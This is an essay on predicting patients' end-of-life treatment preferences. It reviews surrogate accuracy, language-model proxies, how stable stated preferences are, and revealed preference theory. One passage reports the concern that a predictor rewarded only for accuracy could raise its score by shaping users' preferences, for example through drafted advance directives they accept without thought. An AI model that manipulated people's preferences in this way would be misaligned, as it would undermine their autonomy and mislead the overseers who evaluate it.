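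The 50 patients in this experiment were synthetic, with answers that Cheng and colleagues generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. The test shows that GPT-4 can partly recover a pattern of choices from examples, but real patients' choices may be less regular. Cheng and colleagues call the accuracy comparable to that of surrogates, but surrogates in the usual study don't first read 28 of the patient's answers to nearly identical questions. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract on a similar use of language models, makes a comparison that favours the models even more, because it puts the typical accuracy of caregivers at 50%, far below the 68% in the 2006 review.

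A language model may also be the wrong tool for predicting patients' choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models tried to predict individual people's judgements about who should receive a donated kidney. Showing them 20 of a person's earlier decisions produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82.4% of the time, or 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. These were moral judgements about other people's treatment, so the percentages do not carry over to patients' choices for themselves. But they show that language models can miss much of the information in a person's answers, so another kind of model might improve on the 70% that GPT-4 achieved with 28 answers.

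In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 participants in Singapore, all aged 40 or over, entered their own preferences into ACPAgent, a prototype proxy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They then went through five scenarios about resuscitation, from a treatable infection to a final one in which the patient had a few weeks left to live, reduced consciousness and a family that disagreed. Participants and ACPAgent agreed on 86.7% of the decisions, which would be 65 out of 75.

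A rule like the one from 2007 might also have scored well, since the outlook was fairly good in two of the scenarios and bad in the other three. Sim and colleagues mainly wanted to learn what role people would give such an agent, not to measure its accuracy. Some participants imagined it as a legal proxy, and others as a teaching aid or an adviser whose decisions a human would have to approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them. For people in that position, the alternative to a model may be a doctor or a public guardian who has never met them, rather than a well-informed relative.

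ACPAgent still relies on someone asking people what they want while they can answer. It then applies their stated preferences to particular situations. This could be valuable because relatives seem to be poor at applying those preferences themselves. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, reading the patient's directive did not make surrogates more accurate. But such a system would not help the daughter in the opening example, because her mother never set one up.

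### From group statistics to a personal predictor

Some philosophers object to the PPP even if its predictions are good. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares it to a judge who gives an offender a longer sentence because people of the same race reoffend more often. Sharadin thinks a sentence should depend only on what causally affects this offender's disposition to reoffend. By the same reasoning, a decision about resuscitation should depend only on what disposes this patient to want or refuse it, not on a correlation between race and wanting resuscitation.

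The comparison is imperfect because a judge sentences an offender against their will, while a PPP is meant to find out what the patient wanted. Relatives also rely on group membership. Hammami and colleagues traced part of relatives' accuracy to shared background. A daughter who reasons that her mother would have wanted treatment because she was a devout Catholic is using a correlation. Unless she also knows what her mother's faith meant to her, which a PPP has no data on, her inference is no more personal than the PPP's.

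*AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a use for predictors that avoids the objection. When nobody knows what a patient would have chosen, as often happens in intensive care, doctors have to decide in the patient's best interests. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, consistent and quick, even if it is wrong to use impersonal information for substituted judgement. This seems right, because if best interests means what a reasonable person would want, data on what people want are relevant even if they don't describe the individual patient.

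Earp and colleagues designed the personalised patient preference predictor (P4) to answer the objection. A P4 would be an existing language model that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, questionnaires or interviews. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they reply to all the published criticism they knew of. They acknowledge that nobody had yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their proposal, but describe Starke and colleagues' model as a preliminary version of the idea.

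That description is generous, because Starke and colleagues' model learned from more than a thousand other people how values and circumstances relate to wanting resuscitation, then applied that pattern to each new person. Knowing that someone prays daily and dreads being a burden puts them in a narrower group than knowing their age and sex does, but the link between the group and the choice still comes from other people. To some extent, this is true of any predictor that has never seen the patient answer the question at hand. Even a P4 that had memorised a man's emails would need to have learned from other people's writing that someone who pities a relative for being unable to speak is likely to dread losing their own speech.

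Earp and colleagues also hope that a P4 would be much more accurate than surrogates, but the comparison they make gives no reason to expect it to outperform the family. They cite the study by Park, Zou and colleagues, in which language models answered survey questions on behalf of people who had given long interviews, and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. As they explain, though, the 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models' actual accuracy would be 68%, the same as the figure for surrogates in the 2006 review.

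### Is a personal predictor ever needed?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues that a P4 can do what its inventors want only when nobody needs it. For a P4 to succeed, its prediction must be close to what the patient would have chosen, and it must rest on evidence of the patient's own beliefs and values rather than on statistics about other people.

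If the patient's emails and records contain such evidence, for example a discussion with her family about what she would want, Marchegiani argues that the P4 can meet both conditions but is unnecessary, because the family and doctors can read the discussion themselves. The P4 is also worse than the original discussion, because fine-tuning strips away the context. A remark counts the same whether the patient made it last month or 20 years ago, to a friend or to a doctor, in earnest or as a joke.

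Without such evidence, the P4 will still produce an answer, and it may even sound like the patient. Marchegiani illustrates where the answer would come from by imagining that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films also tend to refuse life support after severe brain damage. A language model that had picked up this correlation might predict that a patient with those habits would refuse. Even if the prediction was right, it would be based on group data, as a PPP's is, but with a PPP everyone at least knows this.

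Marchegiani therefore proposes a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's digital records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The patient's next of kin would then weigh the evidence with the doctors.

Some evidence about a patient's wishes is relevant without settling the matter. The mother on the ventilator may have turned down an operation, nursed a brother after his stroke, complained about depending on a walking frame and given money to a hospice. None of these facts reveals whether she would want resuscitation, but together they may make one answer much more likely. Someone has to work out what they imply together, which reading them aloud doesn't do. The tests of language models used this kind of evidence, since the patients had answered similar questions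 but not the one the model had to predict. A model is useful if it combines such evidence better than relatives do.

Marchegiani's argument is stronger as a criticism of how developers would build a P4. A family that receives only a prediction can't tell whether it is based on a letter the patient wrote or on what strangers tend to want. Earp and colleagues partly agree, since they imagine a P4 that cites an email to support its prediction, in which a man named John said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. But a language model can invent such an email, so the family would need to see the original. The obvious solution is a system that gives the documents behind its estimate and indicates when it has found none.

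### Objections that better accuracy would answer

Several objections to the P4 are doubts about its accuracy. Sharadin points out that small changes in the wording of a question, such as its politeness or punctuation, can substantially change a language model's output, and such details should not affect a patient's treatment. Others worry that people present a flattering version of themselves on social media, so a model trained on their posts would predict the choices of that version instead of their own. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor or relative. They propose using interviews, questionnaires and medical records in addition to social media, or instead of it.

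Before they published their own predictor, Starke and Ralf Jox warned that a P4 might predict the view most common in its original training data when the patient held the opposite view. Percentage accuracy is a poor way to detect this fault, because the most common view is usually the patient's own. A P4 that ignored everything it had learned about the patient could still match the surrogates' accuracy, as the 2007 rule did. Researchers would need to report how often the P4 was right about patients with minority views, and whether it did better with the patient's own data than with a stranger's.

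One group of critics, Rzepiński and colleagues, wants certainty that the prediction matches the patient's preferences, not just a good success rate. No surrogate could meet that standard either. Earp and colleagues respond that the only sensible approach is to compare the available methods with each other. Besides the usual hypothetical scenarios, they suggest studying people who are about to lose the capacity to decide. Researchers could predict each person's choice from data that predate the illness, then compare the prediction with what the person says shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, with what they say afterwards.

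Researchers disagree about how accurate a P4 must be to justify its costs. Earp and colleagues originally wrote that it need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Their critics reply that this ignores the cost of securing the data, training staff and regulating the system, and that a P4 should demonstrably outperform relatives before anyone uses it to question their judgement. The ethicist Heidi Mertes would rather spend the money on advance directives, which ask people what they want. Earp and colleagues respond by citing a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Most people also haven't written a directive, despite decades of encouragement. This is a fair reply about past efforts, but a P4 that learns from long interviews would take more of people's time than filling in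 a directive.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025), a review in a journal of critical care, notes that nobody has successfully introduced a predictor into clinical practice in the nearly two decades since the idea appeared. The review attributes this to designers treating predictors as elaborate substitutes for advance directives, which summarise a few general preferences, rather than to poor accuracy or ethical doubts. Doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with particular decisions at particular times, while the patient's outlook is changing and the family is still taking in the news. If this is correct, even a model that predicts general preferences about resuscitation with 90% accuracy might go unused.

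### What a perfect predictor would leave unresolved

If a predictor always gave the answer the patient would have given, doubts about prompts, social media and majority views would disappear, but some objections to predictors would remain.

Sharadin's complaint about group statistics concerns the kind of reason doctors may act on, not how often they are right. Starke and Jox make a related point, that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her personal reasons for her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp and colleagues are sceptical. They argue that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, it helps to know this even if nobody understands why. They add that surrogates' errors suggest relatives rarely have the kind of understanding Starke and Jox describe.

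Earp and colleagues are right that a correct prediction is worth having even without an explanation. But autonomy also includes making one's own decisions, and a correct prediction doesn't give the patient that. A pollster who could predict every vote without error would still have no right to fill in the ballots. Likewise, understanding her mother well doesn't give the daughter the right to decide for her. The argument therefore supports using whatever the patient authorised while she could, whether a relative or a machine. Shalowitz and colleagues suggested in 2007 that people could state in an advance directive whether they want a surrogate or the indicator to guide their treatment. If the mother had chosen the indicator, using it would carry out her own decision, even though it relies on group statistics.

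In the survey by Frey and colleagues, people preferred to have a surrogate they had chosen decide for them. A patient who wants her daughter to decide may want this even if a machine would predict the patient's wishes better. In that case, a hospital that followed a perfect predictor against the daughter's judgement would give the patient the treatment she wanted but override her choice of who should decide.

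Critics also fear that predictions will put relatives under pressure. A family that disagrees with the model may feel it has to prove its case, and families in distress may find it hard to resist a definite answer. Greater accuracy would make this worse, because disagreement would be harder to justify. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could decline to use the P4. They also think disagreement could prompt relatives to ask whether they are acting on their own wishes instead of the patient's.

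A predictor might also become accurate for the wrong reason. Sharadin likens the P4 to the recommender systems of video platforms. If developers reward such a system only for accurate predictions, it can improve its score by making people's preferences easier to predict as well as by learning what they are. This can't happen to a patient who is already unconscious, but it could happen to people who use a predictor while they are well, for example if the system drafts an advance directive and asks them to approve it, as some commentators on the P4 have proposed. A person who accepts a draft without much thought will afterwards appear to have held the predicted preference all along, so even perfect agreement between the system and its user wouldn't show that the system had learned what the user wanted.

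Finally, even a perfect prediction of a patient's choice may not tell doctors which treatment to give. Earp and colleagues accept the philosopher Ben Schwan's argument that a P4 should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, which is not always the one she would have chosen. If a patient refused injections only because she was terrified of needles, they say, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs from her once she is unconscious. This is sensible in the needle case, but it makes a P4 much harder to test. Researchers can check a predicted choice against what people say they would choose. If a P4 predicts that someone's values support a treatment she says she would refuse, researchers have no obvious way to tell whether the prediction is wrong or she has misjudged what her values support.

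The Swiss data suggest that the problem goes well beyond phobias. According to *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside a hospital has at most a 25% chance of surviving to go home after resuscitation. Those who knew were 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation, after adjustment for health and social background. Some of the others might change their minds if they learned the true odds. A model trained on their current answers would learn to predict choices based on a factual error, and researchers would score those predictions as correct.

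## How firm is the answer that proxies are checked against?

Most patients give the same answer about life-sustaining treatment when asked again. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies that followed people over time and had enough data to show how many of their choices stayed the same. In 17 of them, more than 70% of choices did. In the other seven, the figure was 70% or lower, so even a relative who knew a patient's first answer would have predicted the second little better than surrogates usually do. The studies' methods of asking, follow-up intervals and definitions of stability differed too much for the review to combine the results into one figure.

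Seriously ill people, people with more education and people who had already planned their care changed their answers less than others did, and refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. Older adults without a serious illness changed their answers more. Many tests of surrogates recruit people like these from the general public, so they check surrogates against less stable answers.

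### How often people change their minds

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) seems to contradict the earlier review. It covered 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients, and in ten of those studies at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. But it counted anyone who changed at least once, and some studies asked as many as seven times. Among the better studies, each additional round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

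Repeated questioning would produce such a rise even if nobody's wishes changed. If every patient, like the woman in the earlier example, had a 90% chance of giving their usual answer each time, 18% would give two different answers over two rounds of questions. Over seven rounds, 52% would change their answer at least once ($1 - 0.9^7 - 0.1^7$), an average rise of about seven percentage points per extra round.

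Random error probably doesn't explain all of the changes, because they were also associated with patients' circumstances. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards preferring aggressive care. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to move from wanting a longer life towards wanting a better one. Advance care planning between the rounds made no significant difference.

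The wish to stay alive may be especially changeable. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six aims over 24 weeks. At least 80% were consistent about each of five aims, such as comfort and independence, but only 61% were consistent about extending life, the aim that resuscitation serves.

In *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (2018), van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues sent questionnaires to Dutch holders of advance directives every 18 months for six years. Of those who had recently been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event, 97% to 98% said their wishes had stayed the same or grown stronger. Van Wijmen and colleagues take this as an answer to critics who think directives go out of date.

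The result is weaker than it looks because the questionnaires asked people whether their wishes had changed instead of comparing their old and new answers. Someone who has forgotten an earlier answer will sincerely report no change. The respondents also belonged to associations that supply directives, in a country where only 7% of people have one, so their views were probably more settled than most people's.

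There is little evidence about the patients for whom these decisions come up most often. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst et al., 2025) found 39 original studies of people over about 60, but few covered people over 80. In the studies that recorded ethnicity, 89% of participants were white.

### What patients believe about resuscitation

A patient may also repeat the same answer for years because she has held the same false belief throughout. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), most of the 1,469 Swiss adults who responded overestimated a 70-year-old's chance of surviving resuscitation outside a hospital, which is below 8%.

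Whether people wanted resuscitation seems to have depended mainly on whether they thought survival was more likely than death. Compared with people who put the chance of survival at 0–25%, those who chose 26–50% were eight percentage points less likely to refuse resuscitation, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who chose either of the two bands above 50% were 22 or 23 points less likely to refuse.

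If correct information lowered support for resuscitation among less-informed respondents by 18 points, the gap between them and the well-informed, the overall share who wanted it would fall from 65% to about 49%, and the most common answer would change from yes to no. The survey can't show that this would happen, because people who dislike the idea of resuscitation may have read more about it. The question also included no alternative, such as comfort care, and Meier and colleagues suspect that this pushed some respondents towards yes.

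A randomised trial comes closer to showing the effect of information. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) assigned 206 junior doctors in six Swiss hospitals to discuss resuscitation with patients in one of two ways. The doctors spoke to 2,663 newly admitted patients, whose average age was 68. The trial excluded patients with almost no chance of a good recovery.

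One group of doctors attended a one-hour workshop on making the decision jointly with the patient, where they learned to use a checklist and a decision aid. The aid contained pictures of a resuscitation and of a patient on a ventilator, and a graph of realistic outcomes. An instructor then sat in on at least three of each doctor's conversations and gave feedback. The other doctors attended a workshop of the same length on general communication skills, then talked to patients in their usual way.

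After the checklist conversations, 50.0% of patients chose not to have resuscitation, compared with 37.2% after the usual ones. Unlike the survey answers, these choices went into the patients' records as instructions to staff. Random assignment made the two groups similar, so the difference implies that at least 12.8% of patients would have chosen differently after the other kind of conversation. A predictor that was always right about patients' choices after a usual conversation would be wrong about at least one patient in eight after the checklist. The clerk who assumes that everyone wants resuscitation would be right 63% of the time after the usual conversations and 50% after the checklist.

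Some evidence favours the answers that patients gave after the checklist. These patients scored an average of 4.0 out of 6 on a resuscitation knowledge test, compared with 3.2 in the other group. They were also less uncertain about their decision, averaging 14 points out of 100 compared with 22. They felt slightly more pressure, but the average was below one point out of ten in both groups.

Becker and colleagues did not collect detailed data on what doctors and patients said to each other, so we can't tell from the trial whether the graph, the pictures or the doctor's manner changed people's minds. A picture of a patient on a ventilator can frighten people as well as inform them.

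The effect faded. Bissmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2026), in *Does Checklist-Guided Shared Decision Making Have a Sustained Effect on Code Status*, checked the records of 1,340 of the surviving patients an average of 3.2 years later. By then, 36.1% of the checklist group and 29.8% of the usual group had an instruction not to resuscitate. The changes they report imply that the same patients had started at about 43% and 27%, so the gap had shrunk from about 15 points to six.

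In the checklist group, 64 patients had gone back to wanting resuscitation and 19 had switched to refusing it. In the usual group, the numbers were 33 and 47. Bissmann and colleagues suggest that later conversations were with doctors who had no training in the checklist, and that some of the original refusals may have reflected the distress of an acute illness. Both groups now scored 2.5 out of 6 on knowledge of resuscitation, and only about a third of the patients interviewed remembered the original conversation, so some patients had kept their choice after forgetting the information behind it.

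Only 12.2% of the patients had changed their instruction. This may make the instructions look more stable than they are, because hospitals record them when patients are admitted, and more than a third of the patients had not been back. If all the changes date from readmissions, about 19% of the 840 people who returned had changed theirs.

### Imagining an unfamiliar life

Even a patient who knows her odds of survival has to imagine what survival would be like. Psychologists use the term affective forecasting for predicting one's own future feelings. When people make these predictions, they often overlook adaptation, the process of getting used to a new condition.

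In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) had dialysis patients and healthy people report their mood repeatedly during their daily lives. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, but healthy people who imagined being on dialysis did not foresee this. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe related work by Ubel and colleagues, in which exercises that prompted people to think about adaptation made their forecasts less pessimistic. This suggests that people imagine becoming ill and forget the years that follow.

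But adaptation is often incomplete. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used two national surveys that had followed people from before they became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped and recovered little. The two studies measured different things, daily mood and life satisfaction, and someone can be cheerful on most days and still judge that her life has become worse. A healthy person who expects disability to lower both may therefore be right about her life satisfaction and wrong about her mood.

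The gap between outsiders and patients is also smaller for some conditions. According to *Health utilities for chronic low back pain*, healthy people would on average accept a 10% shorter life to avoid chronic back pain, and patients with it would accept a 7% shorter one. Back pain is so common that many of the healthy participants had probably had some themselves, whereas few healthy people have spent months on a ventilator.

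Patients can also change their view of a treatment after living with it. In *Satisfaction with treatment decision-making and long-term experiences of life-prolonging treatments*, the share of men with advanced prostate cancer who said they would choose the same treatment again fell from 73.8% at the first follow-up to 65.6% at the last. Some of the decline may reflect the progress of the disease rather than the treatment.

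If people forecast their own feelings badly, somebody who has already had the experience may be a better guide. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested this with students. Some women saw a man's profile and photograph before a five-minute speed date with him and predicted how much they would enjoy it. Others knew only how much another woman, a stranger, had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's predictions were more accurate. Students also predicted how they would feel about critical feedback on their personality more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from the full text of the feedback.

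According to the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), both groups of women expected the profile and photograph to give better predictions, and wanted that information for their next date. The experiments were small, with 25 participants in the first and 88 in the second.

The stranger's report helped, even though she knew nothing about the woman making the forecast, because people tend to react alike. Researchers who study first impressions call this kind of accuracy normative accuracy. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, Gilbert accepts that the method works poorly where people's reactions vary widely. Reports from dialysis patients could correct a healthy person's picture of dialysis, but would be a poor guide for someone whose reaction is unusual.

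Predicting how someone will feel is also different from knowing what they prefer. The mother on the ventilator might have agreed that she would eventually be content in a nursing home but still refused to live there, perhaps because she valued independence more than contentment. A proxy that relied on residents' reports could predict her mood correctly and still get her choice wrong.

Some of the apparent error in forecasts comes from how researchers ask the question. *Accuracy and artifact* (Levine, Lench and Kaplan, 2012) re-examined the finding that people overestimate how strongly an event will affect them. When researchers asked participants to predict how they would feel in general after an election, 75% to 81% misinterpreted the question. Many apparently predicted how they would feel about the election itself. Participants predicted the intensity of their feelings more accurately once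 researchers clarified the task.

### From answers to actions

For some health choices, researchers can compare what people say with what they later do. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Discrete Choice Experiments Predict Health Choices?*, pooled the few studies that had done this. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of people who later took up a product or service, but only 34% of those who didn't, so many people who seemed willing in the survey did not act.

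Whether such a prediction beats a guess of the commonest behaviour depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share $s$ of people take up the service and the two percentages hold throughout, the accuracy is

$$A = 0.88s + 0.34(1 - s)$$

When half the people take it up, this gives 61% accuracy, well above the baseline of 50%. When 80% do, it gives 77%, which is worse than assuming that everyone will. The experiments do better than assuming that everyone makes the most common choice only when uptake is between about 43% and 74%.

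De Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2020), in *Can Healthcare Choice Be Predicted Using Stated Preference Data?*, had more success with influenza vaccination. They compared the survey answers of 377 people with records of what they actually did. A model that allowed for differences in people's tastes, and in how consistently they answered, predicted 91% of the decisions correctly. That accuracy would be less impressive if 85% of the people were vaccinated than if half were. People also decide about influenza vaccination every year, so many respondents could report a habit, whereas a patient asked about coma has to imagine the situation.

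De Bekker-Grob and colleagues interviewed people whose actions had not matched their answers, and the reasons people gave included practical barriers, the influence of other people and what the doctor had done. Reasons like these don't show that the answer was false, since someone can want a vaccination and still miss the appointment.

There is a similar gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that measured both. The median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so a stated $135 corresponded to about $100 in practice. The ratio was much higher in some comparisons.

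Actions are not a perfect standard either, since people often accept whatever option is the default.

### Do people have the preference before the question?

One explanation for these findings is that people already have a preference, and each answer measures it with some error. Another is that people work out at least part of their preference when they are asked, and the way the question is asked affects the result.

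The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported evidence for the second account in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants chose between the bets and later named a price for each separately.

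Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 participants choose between a safer and a riskier bet in several pairs, and also put a price on each bet. People should put a higher price on the bet they prefer, but 127 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, whereas careless answers would have produced reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that naming a price draws attention to the amount one could win, while choosing gives more weight to the chance of winning.

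A simple model makes the difference between the two accounts clearer. Let $a$ be how strongly a person leans towards "yes" when she answers, so that she says yes if $a$ is above zero:

$$a = \theta + b(q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is her lasting inclination, $b(q)$ is the effect of how the question $q$ is asked, including what she has just learned, and $\varepsilon$ is random error. Under the first account $b(q)$ is negligible, while under the second it matters, and in the most extreme version of the second there is hardly any $\theta$. If researchers ask the same question many times and average the answers, the random error cancels out but $b(q)$ remains.

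The extreme form doesn't fit the evidence. Most people repeat most of their choices, and as many as 87% of the patients in the Swiss trial may have had an answer that neither kind of conversation would have changed. But the trial shows that $b(q)$ is large enough to determine the answer for at least one patient in eight. $b(q)$ probably matters most for patients who are close to undecided.

How firm an answer is can also depend on the question. *Where Do Cancer Patients in Receipt of Home-Based Palliative Care* reports a finding by Neergaard and colleagues that patients' ideal place to die changed significantly over time, while the place they thought realistic was more stable. A proxy could identify one of these places correctly but not the other.

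Suppose the mother once wrote on a questionnaire that she would want resuscitation, and her daughter predicts that she would refuse it. If answers are noisy measurements of a settled preference, the daughter may be wrong, or the mother may have given an untypical answer that day. The mother's answer is still the better evidence. Suppose it reflects her lasting preference 90% of the time, the daughter is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both preferences are equally likely beforehand. The mother's answer is then correct in about 79% of their disagreements. While she can still reply, the obvious remedy is to ask her again. Researchers who test proxies could also score them against several answers from each patient, so that a proxy isn't penalised for failing to predict an untypical answer.

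If the question partly creates the preference, asking it again in the same words may only produce the same disagreement. The mother may have answered believing that most people survive resuscitation, while her daughter may have predicted what she would say after a doctor had explained the odds. Both could be right, because they are answering different questions. Two models, one trained on answers from the usual conversations in the Swiss trial and the other on answers from the checklist conversations, could also make opposite predictions about the same patient and each score well on its own test. Anyone who builds or tests a proxy therefore has to specify which conversation it is meant to predict, including what the patient knows and which alternatives she hears about. If a patient's answer would depend on the conversation, her doctors need to know that above all, and a proxy that reports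 only "yes" or "no" doesn't tell them.

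## Does behaviour show what people want?

Choices are appealing evidence of what people want because they can be observed without asking a question. If a patient's answer about resuscitation depends on how a doctor describes it, watching what people do may be more reliable than asking them. Economists built a theory on this idea in the 20th century, and most social media feeds now use a version of it.

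### Consistent choices

The American economist Paul Samuelson started the theory of revealed preference in 1938. He wanted to explain what consumers buy without making claims about their minds. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, the theory counts A as revealed preferred to B. No single purchase can contradict this, but two can. Suppose she buys only apples and oranges:

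| | Apple | Orange | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | A: 2 apples, 4 oranges | $10 | $8 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | B: 4 apples, 2 oranges | $10 | $8 |

In week 1 a shopper bought basket A when she could have bought basket B and had $2 left for more fruit. In week 2 she bought B when she could have bought A and had $2 left. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no fixed ranking of baskets explains both purchases.

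The generalised axiom of revealed preference, which Hal Varian formulated in 1982 from earlier work by Sydney Afriat, rules out contradictions of this kind. Write $p_t$ for the prices at purchase $t$ and $x_t$ for the basket she buys, so that $p_t \cdot x_s$ is what basket $x_s$ would have cost at those prices. Basket $x_t$ is directly revealed preferred to $x_s$ if $p_t \cdot x_t \ge p_t \cdot x_s$. The axiom requires that whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$,

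$$p_s \cdot x_s \le p_s \cdot x_t$$

If a shopper's purchases rank $x_t$ at least as high as $x_s$, then $x_t$ must not have been cheaper than $x_s$ on the day she bought $x_s$. The shopper's purchases violate this condition because A cost $8 on the day she paid $10 for B.

Afriat proved that a set of purchases passes the test exactly when some stable ranking, in which more is better, would make every purchase the best one the shopper could afford. Passing does not establish what she wants, because many different rankings usually fit the same purchases. The ranking may also be someone else's. If she buys whatever her doctor's diet sheet prescribes, her purchases can pass the test but reflect the doctor's priorities. And sometimes she could not have failed. If she had $30 to spend in week 2, any basket that used up the money would have cost at least $15 at week 1 prices. That was more than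 she had in week 1, so no such basket could have contradicted her first choice.

Failing the test is weak evidence too. Perhaps a friend who loves apples came to stay in week 2.

### What else goes into a choice

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that a choice reflects more than the chooser's wants. In one of his later examples, a dinner guest takes nothing when only one apple is left in the fruit bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. He wants an apple in both cases, but a norm against taking the last one stops him in the first. An observer who inferred his preferences from his choices alone would have to conclude that he prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second.

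The options on offer can also change what a person believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. She would still like tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine would change what she believes about the acquaintance.

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their preferences, even when the options stay the same. Suppose the mother on the ventilator, who turned down an operation five years ago, would have accepted any operation with at least an even chance of success but thought this one had a 20% chance. Another woman refused the same operation because she dislikes surgery so much that she would want a 90% chance, and she thought it had 70%. If a surgeon had convinced them both that the chance was 80%, the mother would have accepted and the other woman would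 still have refused. Their original refusals look identical in the medical record, and programs that try to learn goals from behaviour face a mathematical form of the same ambiguity.

Economists have two main replies to Sen. The first is to describe the options in more detail. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so the guest is consistent. This works for the guest, but an economist who can always add another detail will never find anyone inconsistent, which makes the test empty. The analyst needs an independent reason to think the detail matters to the person, and the simplest way to get one is to ask them.

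The second reply is that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this view in 2008 by arguing that economics tries to explain and predict choices, not to measure happiness. That is reasonable for someone who needs to know how a tax on oranges will affect sales, but it doesn't help anyone trying to do what another person would want. Sen thought economists exaggerated the difficulty of asking people what they want and underestimated the difficulty of interpreting their choices.

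### The option people get if they do nothing

Retirement saving is the best-known case in which people's choices suggest opposite preferences. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers offer. Some employees had to sign up if they wanted to save. The employer enrolled later recruits automatically, at a preset contribution rate and in a preset fund, but they could opt out or change either setting.

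Participation was much higher under automatic enrolment. A substantial share of the automatically enrolled savers also kept both the preset rate and the preset fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. If the two groups wanted similar things, many of the later employees would have chosen differently under the earlier rules. An observer would have inferred a preference for saving under automatic enrolment and a preference against it under the earlier rules.

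In an invented example, 40 of 100 employees will join the savings plan under any rule, 20 will stay out under any rule, and 40 will keep whatever default they are given. If people have to sign up, 40 join. If enrolment is automatic, 80 stay in. An analyst who saw only the first figure might conclude that most employees don't want to save, and one who saw only the second might conclude that most do. With both figures, an analyst can infer that between 40 and 80 employees favour saving. The 40 who never acted reveal very little about what they want, but those who signed up under the first rule or opted out under the second gave evidence of their preferences by acting against the default.

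Inertia is only part of the explanation. Madrian and Shea think that some employees also took the default as investment advice. Those employees may have wanted a sensible retirement plan and believed that their employer had picked one, which is Sen's point about beliefs again. If so, they would have behaved differently had they learned that nobody intended the preset fund as a recommendation.

Hospitals also have a default: they try resuscitation unless the patient has refused it. If the mother's file contains no refusal, that doesn't show she decided in favour. A written refusal would be much better evidence of what she wanted, because somebody had to act to put it there.

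### One user with two selves

Online services draw the same kind of inference thousands of times a day from clicks, viewing time and replies, which their designers call engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the designers to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of potato chips. The guest may have loved the chips and want more, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach.

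Their mathematical model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user looks at items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Whenever an item appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next without thinking. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing roughly how such visits tend to go.

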